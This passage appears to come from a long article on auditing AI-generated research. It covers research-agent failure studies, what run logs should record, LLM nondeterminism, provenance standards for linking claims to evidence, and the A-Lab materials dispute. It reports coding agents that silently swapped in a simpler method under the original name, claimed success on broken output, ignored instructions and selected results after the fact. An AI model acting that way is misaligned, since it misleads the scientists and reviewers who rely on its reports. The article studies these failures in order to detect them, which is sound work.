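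### When the method changes during the run

Besides distorting real results through selection, a paper can describe an experiment that never took place. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried to turn four machine learning ideas into papers, using Gemini 2.5 Pro for planning and Claude Code, with Claude models from 2025, for experiments and writing. Three attempts failed, and the fourth led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI first authors.

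Of the six recurring failures described, "implementation drift" may be the hardest to see in a paper. One project was meant to train a planner that searches a tree of possible futures. Training was so slow that it completed less than 1% of its steps in an hour. The coding agent switched to a simpler standard method without tree search, but the project kept its original name. A separate evaluation agent noticed and called the name a "misnomer". Without that check, a paper could have credited tree search with results that came from the simpler method.

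The agents also lost track of earlier decisions, so comparison methods ran with settings that differed from the plan. They used outdated software from their training data, even when instructed to use something else. They reported success when the output was plainly broken. The evaluation agent sometimes missed this because it read the coding agent's summaries instead of the raw logs.

The last two failures were gaps in specialist knowledge and poor judgment about experiments. In one case, the system went on to test a hypothesis even though its baseline performed 95% below published levels. Another experiment could not show which of two methods was better because it used a single random seed and a task so easy that both scored almost perfectly.

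Trehan and Chopra toned down overoptimistic claims while editing with Claude Code, so readers of a final version may see little of that overoptimism. Their four ideas show that these failures happen, but Trehan and Chopra did not measure how often.

### How agents treat evidence

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, did measure how often failures occur, but they studied a different kind of failure. They ran three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, more than 25,000 times in total on tasks from eight scientific domains. Some tasks follow a known procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others require the model to form hypotheses, for example to identify the metal ions in a solution by adding reagents and observing what happens.

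A language model labelled the steps in a sample of the traces as hypotheses, tests, evidence, judgments, updates or commitments to a conclusion, and recorded how the steps depended on each other. In 68% of the traces, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis that it never tested. It revised a belief because of contrary evidence in only 26%, and tested one hypothesis in several independent ways in 7%. In a check of 25 traces, the model's labels agreed with human ones 95.7% of the time.

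An agent can reach the right answer in this way, and a test that scores only answers will not show how it did so. Ríos-García and colleagues argue that such an answer is weak evidence of how reliable the agent will be on the next problem. Repeated runs support this, since the chance that four independent attempts would all succeed was below 10% on tasks that required hypotheses. A better harness may not help much, because differences in the models' reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, while the choice between two harness designs accounted for only 1.5%.

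The 68% figure is harder to interpret than it looks, partly because the rate was highest, at 82%, on tasks with a known procedure, where an agent can often move on from an expected result without comment. The rate was still high, at 60%, on tasks that required hypotheses. The traces also contain only the reasoning that the models wrote down. The newest of the three models dates from September 2025.

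### Research runs from 2026

Hidden or misrepresented experiments seem to be less common with newer models, at least in the few long runs that people have examined closely. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and six days to work on each. They read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved, and found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and supplied a script that reproduced every result.

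The agents also rejected promising hypotheses after testing them on small datasets they had hand-picked or generated, then presented weak negative results as findings. They ignored instructions about how long to explore. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The researchers who wrote the two unpublished papers reviewed the agents' work and saw many of these problems in the finished text, but unlike most reviewers, they had spent months on the same questions.

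Gusev and Bernal Neira also found no major scientific error in the part of their agents' output that they checked. They argue that a limitation measured on one model is evidence about that model on that date. By that standard, the percentages from Luo and colleagues describe two systems in 2025 and are not evidence about a system built on a 2026 model. Only for post-hoc selection is there direct evidence from newer models, and it remains a serious problem in them.

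### Finding errors with and without the record

Luo and colleagues also measured how much the logs and code help an auditor. For each of their four kinds of error, they assembled 200 projects by the two systems, half with the error and half without. They used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to determine whether each project contained the error. The judge received the task description, a list of things to look for, and either the paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

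| Error | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, paper with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, this judge did about as well as guessing, which would give 50%. With the logs and code, it found 78.3% of the errors, up from 47.0%, and its F1 score rose from 0.48 to 0.75.

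Leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the real projects, so the team inserted these errors by hand. For leakage, they added the test data to the training data in the code and altered the logs to match. They mention no change to the paper, so a judge who saw only the paper may have had nothing to find. Readers are in the same position when a real system leaks data without reporting it. But planted errors with matching log entries may be easier to spot in the record than natural ones, so 80% could be too optimistic.

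Even with the full record, the judge wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. Wrong flags make up a larger share of all flags when errors are less common than in the experiment. Suppose 100 of 1,000 submitted papers contain one of these errors. The judge would flag about 78 of them, along with 270 of the 900 sound papers, so fewer than a quarter of its flags would be correct. The judge could help an editor decide which papers to examine first, but a flag would be a poor reason to reject a paper.

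Gemini 2.5 Flash was a fast, inexpensive model from 2025, and stronger models have since audited newer systems. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require logs and code with every AI-generated paper. They also warn that their method may miss errors that never appear in the logs. A more capable judge would not necessarily catch those errors either.

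## What the log of a run should record

Many developers publish too little of the record for an outside audit. Ding and colleagues examined 24 autonomous research systems and found that developers had released code for 83% of them, but had released the random seeds or traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%.

### The conditions of the run

The log should begin with the conditions under which the run took place, because the later events are hard to interpret without them.

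| Condition | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | The name requested and the exact version that answered |
| Prompts | The full text of the task, the standing instructions and the descriptions of the tools |
| Harness | Its version and settings, including how much text the model can see at once |
| Sampling | Temperature and similar settings, and the level of reasoning effort |
| Random seeds | The seed of every experiment, and of the model calls if the provider accepts one |
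| Software | The operating system and the version of every package |
| Data | The source and version of each dataset, with a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the file) |
| Hardware | The type and number of processors |
| Budget | The limits on time, money, steps and text, and how much the run used |

The sampling settings control how a language model picks its next token (a word or part of one) from the probabilities it gives to all possible tokens. At temperature zero it always picks the most probable token, and at higher temperatures it picks others more often. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some frontier models no longer accept a temperature setting. For those models, the log should record that the provider controlled the temperature.

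The log should record the harness settings, which are easy to overlook. For *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, Bansal and Balaji (2026) recorded AI agents working on scientific tasks. Their harness allowed 30 steps. From step 15 it nudged the agent to conclude, and at step 25 it told the agent to do so. If an agent stops at step 16, a reader needs to know about the nudge to judge whether the agent had finished its work.

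The size of a model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once, can also affect its work. Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, ran three experiments with a lead agent and several specialist agents. In the second, the context window held 200,000 tokens instead of a million, and the harness had to compress the lead agent's conversation 21 times, compared with once or twice in the others. The specialists caught 51% of the errors in that experiment, against 33% and 34% in the other two, and often corrected what the lead agent had said about their programs. Luthra and colleagues suggest the smaller window as a possible reason, which they could do only because they had recorded its size. Even this study of auditing lists the reasoning effort for its first experiment as "not logged".

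### The events

After the conditions, the log should record each event with its time and the agent, tool or person responsible. It should include the full input and output of each model call. For each tool call, it should include the exact input and the raw output, since an online database may give a different answer next month. A summary by the agent can't replace these records because it can hide a failure, as one did for Trehan and Chopra.

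When an agent changes a file, the log should keep the old and new text. It should also keep every error and retry, because the final version of a script does not show how many attempts came before it.

The log should also include abandoned branches. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* recommends recording each rejection as a separate event, because otherwise negative results and failed replications can disappear from the record. It also recommends recording each human instruction as a separate event, linked to the change it caused. Without that link, an agent could later overwrite a scientist's correction without anyone noticing.

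A long run can produce more material than anyone wants to store or read. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability* suggests recording an identifier and a hash for most files, and adding detail for those that support important claims. This saves space, but someone has to decide early which claims are important.

### What existing tools capture and miss

Developers can record some of this with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does while it runs. Its basic unit is the span, which describes one operation, such as a model call, with its duration and any error. Spans can contain other spans, so a whole run forms a tree.

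OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets common names for the details of a model call, including the model requested, the model that answered, the temperature, the seed, the number of tokens and the reason the model stopped. Software that follows the conventions should leave out prompts and model outputs by default, because they are often large and may contain personal data. Recording the inputs and results of tool calls is also optional. With the default settings, an auditor could learn that a model wrote 180 tokens at 2:30 but not what it wrote. A research team therefore has to turn on content recording, or store the content elsewhere and put a reference to it in the span.

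The conventions may still change. OpenTelemetry moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and that repository had no official release by 21 August, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026).

Experiment trackers help researchers compare many versions of a program. MLflow, a popular one, stores the settings, code version, measurements and output files of each execution of a script. In MLflow, each execution is a run, so one run of an agent may contain hundreds of MLflow runs. MLflow can log automatically for common machine learning libraries. Otherwise it stores only what the script sends, so an agent that writes the script also decides what to log. An experiment without logging commands may leave no entry.

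MLflow can also trace model calls. Databricks, which offers a hosted version of MLflow, describes spans that hold messages, tool parameters and retrieved documents. A tag can link the trace to the exact version of the source code, but users can edit tags later, which makes them weaker evidence.

Version control systems such as git store successive versions of files and show which lines changed between them. They preserve code well, and extensions such as DVC do the same for large datasets. But git stores only what someone commits. If an agent rewrites a script five times between commits, the first four versions are lost. Git also has no record of the runs themselves unless someone saves their output as files.

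The three kinds of tool work best together, with each recording the same run identifier and code version. Connecting a sentence in the paper to the measurement that supports it still requires a separate kind of record.

### One step in a trace

OpenDiscoveryTrace records each step in nine main fields. The example below is invented, but based on an error that Bansal and Balaji describe. An agent has to find the location of the human gene TP53, but searches PubChem, a database of chemical compounds.

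| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Step number | 0 |
| Time | 16 April 2026, 14:30:00 UTC |
| Phase | Literature review |
| Thought | "I will look up TP53 in a public database." |
| Action | Tool: database query. Input: PubChem, compound name "TP53". Output: no match |
| Observation | PubChem has no compound with this name |
| Error | Tool error: compound not found |
| Reason for revision | TP53 is a gene, so the next query should go to a gene or protein database |
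| Confidence | 0.3 |

The format also stores the step's duration and the first 3,000 characters of the model's raw output. If the output is longer, the log omits the end, which may contain the model's conclusion.

Bansal and Balaji published 558 traces in this format. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted the same 124 tasks in drug discovery, materials science, genomics and scientific literature. The other 186 traces come from smaller open-weight models and from extra runs with live database searches.

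The three frontier models had similar success rates, from 84% to 89%, and the differences could be due to chance. But Claude averaged 2.5 errors per trace, compared with 0.4 for Gemini and 0.08 for GPT-5.4. Two thirds of Claude's errors were misuse of tools, while 84% of GPT-5.4's were errors of reasoning.

These figures need care because the study counts errors in two ways. The averages include only steps in which the harness detected a failure, such as a crashed script. The breakdown by type adds reasoning errors, which software found by searching for phrases such as "mistake" and "let me correct". This search records more errors for a model that openly corrects itself and misses mistakes that a model never notices. On the broader count, Claude had 462 errors and GPT-5.4 had 61, which lowers the ratio between them from about 30 to less than 8.

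Claude averaged 2.5 errors per trace, or about 310 in total, yet made only 350 tool calls, nearly all of them to run Python code. So many failures with one tool might mean that the model and the harness were poorly matched, which would be more an engineering problem than a problem of scientific method. The errors also had no clear link to the outcome. Statistical models used to predict success from the numbers of steps, tool calls, errors and similar features did no better than always guessing the more common result.

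The success rates are uncertain too, because a language model judged the answers and human experts have not yet checked them. The runs were short, with a median of two steps, and some tasks were simple lookups, such as the molecular weight of aspirin. In the main runs, web search was simulated by having the models answer from what they already knew. The study shows that traces can reveal differences that final scores do not show, but it is weak evidence about how these models would behave in a research project lasting days.

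### Why a complete log may not give the same run again

Even if the log records every condition, a second run may go differently. The provider may have retired the model, as happened to Luo and colleagues. Online tools may return new data, and a slow connection can cause an extra retry.

Language models can also vary when nothing in the request has changed. At temperature zero a model should always give the same answer, but Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that hosted models do not. The reason lies in how computers add numbers. They round after each operation, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example:

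(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to change the huge number, so it is lost. A provider's server processes requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) credits Thinking Machines Lab with showing that this is the main cause of the variation. The differences are normally tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes after that builds on a different text.

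Thinking Machines Lab sent the same request 1,000 times to a large open-weight model and got 80 different answers, according to the blog post *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. *CoRun* (2026) notes that fixing the random seed is not enough to prevent this variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors (GPUs) can also change a model's responses, especially when it reasons at length.

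A long run is unlikely to repeat exactly, even if each model call rarely varies. If each call independently has a 1% chance of giving a different output, the chance that a run of 500 calls repeats exactly is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. The true rate may be much higher than 1%. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), gpt-4o-mini gave different outputs about a quarter of the time at temperature zero, and the small open-weight model llama3.1-8b did so less than a tenth of the time.

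The server's operator can remove this source of variation with software whose results do not depend on the batch. Customers of a hosted model have to rely on the provider to do this. Such software was slow until recently. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token for existing methods, and 1.04 to 1.17 times for its own. A laboratory can also run an open-weight model on its own computer with a fixed seed and one request at a time. *Causal Agent Replay* found that runs under these conditions repeat exactly.

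### Three ways to repeat a run

Because of this variation, "we repeated the run" can mean several things. The simplest meaning is that the recorded outputs were replayed. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) built software that saves the input and output of every model call, tool call and routing decision that a developer has marked. During a full replay, each marked step returns its saved output, so the replay needs no model and costs almost nothing. Unmarked steps run live, so one that reads a clock or a changing database may return something new.

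A full replay can show how a run unfolded but not whether its result was right, because it reproduces any wrong number unchanged. To test a correction, Chawla and Koul run selected steps live and take the rest from the record. In one of their examples, an agent received a request for a trade of about $1,000, but its tool sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. When they replaced the faulty tool and replayed the agent's original request, the new tool blocked the trade. A scientist could use the same method to test how correcting one analysis step changes a result while the agent's earlier decisions stay the same. Chawla and Koul tested the method on six short incidents with simulated models, so its performance on long research runs is unknown.

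Re-running the code means executing the saved scripts on the saved data. This is the most useful option for a reader who wants to check a number in a paper. It requires the right software, data and seeds, but no language model unless the experiment itself uses one. Only experiments whose scripts survive can be re-run, so a reader who reproduces a result exactly still cannot tell whether the agent picked that experiment from a hundred others.

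Re-running the agent means giving it the same task and letting it make every decision again. It will probably take a different route, so this tests how stable the conclusion is. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) found that comparing decisions can give a different result from comparing tool calls, because an agent may reach the same decision through different calls, or use the same tools and decide differently. If the tools return saved data, a different conclusion must come from the agent or its model, but with live data the world may have changed as well.

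### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and the log should keep it because it may be the only record of why an agent dropped an experiment. It is also hard to replace later. Luthra and colleagues cite a 2026 study that reconstructed what happened during microscope sessions from the instruments' events but could not fully recover the reasons for the decisions.

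A model's written reasoning is incomplete evidence of why it acted. In 2026, Gunsilius and colleagues saw an agent try, without success, to limit its own search. A trace of a single run could show the attempt but not the remaining bias. An auditor should therefore treat the reasoning as a lead and check it against the code, the tool calls and the results.

Outsiders may not see the reasoning either. Bansal and Balaji release it word for word only where the model provider's terms allow. For other traces, they publish a summary of the phases, tool calls and errors.

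### Physical experiments

Software experiments can be rerun, but a laboratory may have used up or altered its sample, in which case the log has to preserve what can't be measured again. At a minimum, it needs an identifier for each sample, the instrument's calibration and raw files, and any operator approvals. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability* adds that measurements may arrive long after the agent planned them, so each one needs a link to its sample as well as a timestamp. With the raw files and the rule for interpreting them, a critic of a laboratory such as A-Lab could tell whether a disputed result came from the measurement or its interpretation.

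The X-ray experiments by Luthra and colleagues show what such a log can look like. Over three sessions totalling more than 50 hours, one scientist and a team of agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 studied thin films of nanoparticles at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. The lead agent turned the scientist's goals into tasks. Four specialist agents operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and reported the results.

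The team kept all 4,794 messages between the participants and every change the agents made with their editing tools, including the old and new text, the time and the author. Each measurement had a sequence number. The program that chose the next position wrote this number to a file, the instrument program took the image and logged it under the same number, and the analysis program added its results to a log that it could extend but not overwrite. A reader can therefore follow a measurement through all three programs.

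A log should record more than the intended settings, because in two incidents these differed from the actual values. The scientist gave the agents the nominal distance between the sample and the detector, but calibration data from a reference material showed that this distance was inaccurate. Later, the lead agent confirmed that the smallest step between measurements was 0.01 mm, but the scientist saw on a live plot that the positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. A specialist agent then found and fixed the fault in the code.

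To find out who contributed what, Luthra and colleagues used another model, Claude Opus 5.5, to search the messages for ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. The model made two separate passes, and if only one found a contribution, two of three further checks had to confirm it. The model then linked decisions to the ideas and evidence behind them, and to the code changes that followed. Credit for an idea went to whoever proposed it, for a decision to whoever made it, and for a correction to whoever first caught the error.

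The scientist wrote less than 1% of the text but made 31% to 38% of the decisions, while the lead agent made 53% to 58%. The volume of text is therefore a poor guide to a person's role. About half of all decisions drew on an idea or evidence from another participant, and 59% to 68% of corrections involved at least two participants. The log recorded the scientist's requests separately from the final approvals. For the 23 changes the scientist requested to the automated experiment, the first new measurement came a median of 22 minutes after the request and 12 minutes after the approval.

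These attributions depend partly on judgment. When two people labelled the main purpose of 60 messages, their agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). A human checker confirmed 62% to 86% of the sampled chains of events, depending on the type and the session, and two OpenAI models confirmed 79% to 94%. When Luthra and colleagues counted only chains that both OpenAI models accepted, the share of decisions that drew on others fell to between 37% and 46%. The main pattern held, but any single link from an idea to a decision could easily be wrong. The study also covers only one scientist at one instrument, so the division of work may be very different elsewhere.

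## Linking each claim to its evidence

Luthra and colleagues had to reconstruct afterwards which evidence lay behind each decision in their X-ray study. The same difficulty arises with a sentence in a paper. In the earlier example, a draft claims a 4.2-point gain in accuracy. The log may contain the experiment, the measurement file and the model call that produced the sentence, among hundreds of other events in chronological order. But the order does not show which measurement the sentence relies on, because the agent may have run three versions of the experiment and read all three results before it wrote anything.

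*Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, an August 2026 proposal from Argonne National Laboratory, explains why existing tools leave this gap. One laboratory's developers can add the missing link by hand, for example by naming the results file in a tag, but another laboratory will do it differently. Two teams could therefore both log every model call and still have no common way to search for unsupported claims.

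### PROV and RO-Crate

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, has a general vocabulary for provenance called *PROV-DM* (2013). It defines three basic types. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An *activity* takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An *agent* bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's actions, and can be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. A draft and its revision can be separate entities, each with its own history.

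For the accuracy experiment, a PROV record might contain these statements:

- The experiment `used` the files data.csv and train.py.
- The file results.json `wasGeneratedBy` the experiment.
- The experiment `wasAssociatedWith` the AI agent, which `actedOnBehalfOf` a scientist.
- The writing step `used` results.json, and the draft `wasGeneratedBy` the writing step.
- The draft `wasDerivedFrom` results.json and `wasAttributedTo` the AI agent.

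The derivation statement does not follow from the others. W3C gives the example of an artist who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The artist used that paint while making the picture, but the picture does not derive from it. An AI agent can likewise open a results file and then write a sentence that has nothing to do with it. In PROV, whoever makes the record decides when a derivation exists. Even a correct derivation link does not show that the file supports the sentence, because a sentence that misreports a number from the file still derives from that file.

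RO-Crate is a standard for packaging research files together with a description of them. Each package contains a file called ro-crate-metadata.json, which describes the dataset as a whole and, optionally, its individual files and the people, software and equipment behind them. The description is a flat list of entries that refer to each other by identifier, as RO-Crate's introduction explains. One entry identifies the file as RO-Crate metadata and points to another, which describes the whole dataset. A further entry could describe the accuracy experiment:

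```
{
  "@id": "#experiment-7",
  "@type": "CreateAction",
  "agent": {"@id": "#scientist"},
  "instrument": {"@id": "train.py"},
  "object": {"@id": "data.csv"},
  "result": {"@id": "results.json"}
}
```

Here the instrument is the program, the object is its input, and the result is its output. Anyone who downloads the package can see how the program produced the results file, even without access to the laboratory's database.

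### Provenance for AI agents

PROV predates language models, so it has no special categories for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. It defines an AI agent as a type of PROV agent, each tool use and model call as an activity, and each prompt and response as an entity. The record also includes the model's name, provider and settings. Developers add one line of code to each tool and put a wrapper around the model, and the software then captures this information automatically.

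The team designed it partly for a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Sensors measure each layer of metal, and a physics model predicts the effects of several settings for the next layer. An analysis program scores the options, and an agent that uses GPT-4o picks one. Each choice influences the next, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the part. An engineer can trace the links from a surprising choice at layer 2 back to the prompt, response, scores and sensor data, or forward to the later layers it affected.

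Souza and colleagues demonstrated these searches on a workflow that imitated the printing process, because the live connection between the sensors and the simulation was still under development. They showed that the searches are possible, but did not measure how often the searches lead to the true cause of an error. Their model can connect a decision to the model call behind it, but it has no category for a claim in a paper, so it cannot connect a sentence to the measurement that supports it.

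### Claims as artifacts

The Argonne proposal fills this gap by storing each claim as an artifact with its own identifier, like a dataset or a figure. It also keeps separate records of four matters that a single "depends on" link would confuse:

- **Derivation:** which earlier artifacts this one came from.
- **Evidence:** which measurement or source supports a claim, and where exactly to find it.
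- **Evaluation:** who or what checked an artifact, and with what verdict.
- **Steering:** which human instruction changed the course of the run.

A program may derive from a good earlier version but be scored with an unreliable test. An agent may revise its plan because of a scientist's instruction and still violate that instruction.

The proposal uses the claim of a 4.2-point gain as its example. The table follows the example's six records, using invented measurements. In the log, accuracy is 81.0% for the old method and 82.5% for the new one, a gain of only 1.5 points.

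| Step | Record | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Experiment log | Identifier `i_exp`, a hash of the file and the location of the results table |
| 2 | Draft | Identifier `i_draft` and a hash of the text |
| 3 | Extraction (derivation) | `i_claim` comes from `i_draft`; the version of the extraction program |
| 4 | Claim, with its evidence | "The new method improves accuracy by 4.2 points"; evidence in `i_exp`, with the exact rows and the values 81.0 and 82.5 |
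| 5 | Verification | A number checker compares `i_claim` with `i_exp` |
| 6 | Verdict (evaluation) | `i_claim` is unsupported; claimed gain 4.2, gain in the log 1.5 |

A reviewer can now search for every claim in the final draft whose verdict is "unsupported". The search returns `i_claim` and both numbers. Without reading the other events in the log, the reviewer can open the rows in the experiment log or follow the derivation back to the draft. A developer who wants to know why the agent wrote 4.2 can continue to the original model call, also without reading the other events.

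The six records end with the failed check, so they include no steering. If a scientist then told the agent to correct the sentence, the instruction would become a steering record linked to the revision it caused. The revision would create a new claim of 1.5 points, derived from the old one, and the checker would give it a separate verdict. The old claim and its verdict would stay in the log. A later version of the checker could produce a different verdict on the same claim without overwriting the first, because each verdict is stored with the version that produced it.

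The evidence record has to be precise. In another example from the proposal, a draft reports 87.4 where the results table has 84.7. A reader who knows only which table the sentence cites could easily miss the swapped digits, but a simple program can compare the two values if the record identifies the exact cell.

Laboratories can export most of this to the older standards. Artifacts become PROV entities, operations become activities, and the files fit into an RO-Crate package. The evidence links, verdicts and steering records need their own fields, because nobody can search them reliably as free text. ScientistOne already ties claims to evidence as it writes, so the basic idea is practical. The Argonne team suggests comparing how quickly reviewers find unsupported claims with and without these records, but has not reported such a test.

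### Measuring auditability

*From Fluent to Verifiable*, a February 2026 paper on research agents, defines auditability at the level of claims. An agent is auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them:

E_verify ≪ E_generate

The reviewers may use only the agent's output, its structured provenance records and the sources it cites. A system fails if they have to rerun experiments or piece together the reasoning from logs.

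The definition doesn't specify how to measure effort. The first AI Scientist could produce a paper for less than $15, which would pay for about 15 minutes of an expert's time at $60 an hour. If effort is measured in money, almost no paper that a person checks carefully could meet the definition. It makes more sense to compare the time spent checking with the time an expert would need to do the research, as the paper itself does when it discusses The AI Scientist's errors.

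The paper proposes four measures:

- **Provenance coverage** is the share of claims with a complete path from a source, through any reasoning steps, to the claim.
- **Provenance soundness** is the share of citations in which the source actually supports the claim.
- **Contradiction transparency** is the share of conflicts between sources that the agent detects and reports.
- **Audit effort** is the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim, measured on a sample.

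Soundness is necessary because a real, relevant source may not support the claim. Many agents find papers by similarity search, which looks for texts on the same subject. A search for "treatment X reduces symptom Y" can return a study that found no such effect, because it mentions the same treatment and symptom. Relevance is therefore weak evidence of support. *From Fluent to Verifiable* considers this problem a basic mathematical limit of systems that use similarity search. That is too strong for a whole agent, since a model that reads the study may notice the negative result.

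Consider an invented report with ten claims. Eight have complete paths to their sources and two have none, so

coverage = 8/10 = 0.80.

The eight traceable claims contain 12 citations in total. To calculate soundness, a language model scores each citation from 0 to 1 according to how strongly the source implies the claim, and a citation counts as valid if it scores above a chosen threshold, such as 0.5. If nine citations pass,

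soundness = 9/12 = 0.75.

The number of claims with support cannot be calculated from these two scores. If the three invalid citations are all extra references for claims that also have a valid one, all eight traceable claims have support. If three claims each rely on a single invalid citation, only five of the ten claims do. A report should therefore also give the share of claims with at least one valid source, and state whether each score is a share of citations or of claims. The paper's own example has a soundness of 0.25, which is described as one valid citation out of four in the figure but as a share of claims with complete paths in the text.

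Contradiction transparency is harder to calculate. If the sources conflict on four points and the report mentions one, the score is 0.25, but an evaluator has to find the other three conflicts first. Missing any of them makes the score too high. Measuring audit effort takes experts' time, so the paper suggests counting the steps and sources in a claim's path as an easier substitute. That count could also mislead, because a path's only source may be a long and difficult proof.

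### The A-Lab dispute

The dispute over A-Lab shows how missing links between claims and evidence can prolong an argument about a physical experiment. This robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, mixes and heats powders to make compounds predicted by computer. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it had made 41 novel compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. To their knowledge, 52 of the 58 targets had no previously reported synthesis.

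The laboratory identified its products by X-ray diffraction, which measures how strongly a powder scatters X-rays at different angles. Machine learning models predicted which crystalline compounds, or phases, were present. Another program then used Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of those phases to match the measured pattern. The laboratory aimed for samples in which the target compound made up more than half of the product.

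Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the materials were new. They examined 36 products that the A-Lab team had classed as full successes, including two that needed human help, and found at least one of four problems in 35 of them:

- In 18 cases, the model fitted the measured pattern very poorly.
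- In 8 cases, the structure used for the fit differed from the predicted one.
- In 24 cases, there was no evidence of the atomic order that would distinguish the predicted compound from a known one.
- In 3 cases, the compound was already in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, a standard catalogue.

Mg₃NiO₄ illustrates the problem of order. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate positions, while in a known family of magnesium-nickel oxides they share the same positions at random. The ordered crystal should produce an extra peak at about 21.1 degrees, but the measured pattern had no peak there. The structure file that the A-Lab team supplied with the paper also had the metals sharing positions. Leeman and colleagues concluded that A-Lab had made a member of the known family.

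In 2026, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues replied in *Author Correction* that they had meant "new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had mistakenly been included in the training data, which left 40 reported successes. After re-analysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 and judged four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this analysis after publication. The corrected paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials", and the text acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets.

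The explanation about novelty fits only part of the original paper, so the critics were largely right on this point. The paper did describe the targets as new to the lab, meaning absent from the training data, but its statement that 52 targets had no previous reports referred to the scientific literature.

The A-Lab team and its critics disagree less about identification than their totals suggest. The corrected paper counts a synthesis as successful even if the product is a partly disordered version of the target, so the same sample can be a success for the A-Lab team and a known material for the critics. They do disagree about some of the patterns. The A-Lab team found that all 36 needed the target for a satisfactory fit, while Leeman and colleagues thought that known compounds could explain many of them.

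A public record with the right links would have made most of these questions easier to answer.

| Question | Link needed from each claim | What happened without it |
|---|---|---|
| What did the instrument measure? | The raw diffraction file and instrument settings | The critics reconstructed the data from published plots |
| Which structure did the fit use? | The exact structure file, and any change from the prediction | The critics found eight mismatches after publication |
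| Could a known compound explain the pattern? | The alternatives tested and how well each one fitted | The A-Lab team published a comparison by hand in 2026 |
| New compared with what? | The rule for novelty and the dated database it used | Readers took "novel" to mean new to science |
| Was the target in the training data? | The list of training compounds | One such compound stayed in the paper until 2026 |

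The date of the database snapshot matters because other researchers reported three of the compounds between that date and the publication of the A-Lab paper. A claim that they were new could have been true when the snapshot was taken but false by the time the paper was published.

Some questions would have remained open even with perfect records. For example, tin and antimony scatter X-rays so similarly that diffraction can hardly show whether they occupy separate positions. Only a different kind of measurement could settle this.

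Links also help after a correction. On PubMed Central, a short summary above the corrected paper still describes 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. Searching the links for every text that depends on the withdrawn claim would have found this summary.

### Errors, costs and false claims

Extracting claims from a draft can introduce errors. If the draft states that a method improves accuracy "on all three datasets" and the extraction program drops those words, a checker may approve a claim that holds for only one dataset. Missed claims also distort the scores. In the ten-claim report, a program that overlooked the two untraceable claims would raise coverage from 0.80 to 1.0. An agent could avoid extraction by recording each claim as it writes, but then the system under examination decides what counts as a claim. An auditor could guard against this by independently listing the claims in a few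 passages and comparing them with the record. The Argonne proposal calls granularity, or how finely to divide a study into recorded items, its hardest open question.

How much work all this takes is uncertain. *From Fluent to Verifiable* argues that checking a report by hand can take more effort than generating it, while a program can check a provenance graph in milliseconds per claim. But the studies it cites on the effort involved mostly show that graph-based memory helps agents do their tasks, not that it saves auditors time. Automatic capture, as in PROV-AGENT, keeps the overhead of recording model calls low. Linking a sentence to the right cell of a table takes more work, so laboratories will probably do it first for the numbers and novelty claims that matter most.

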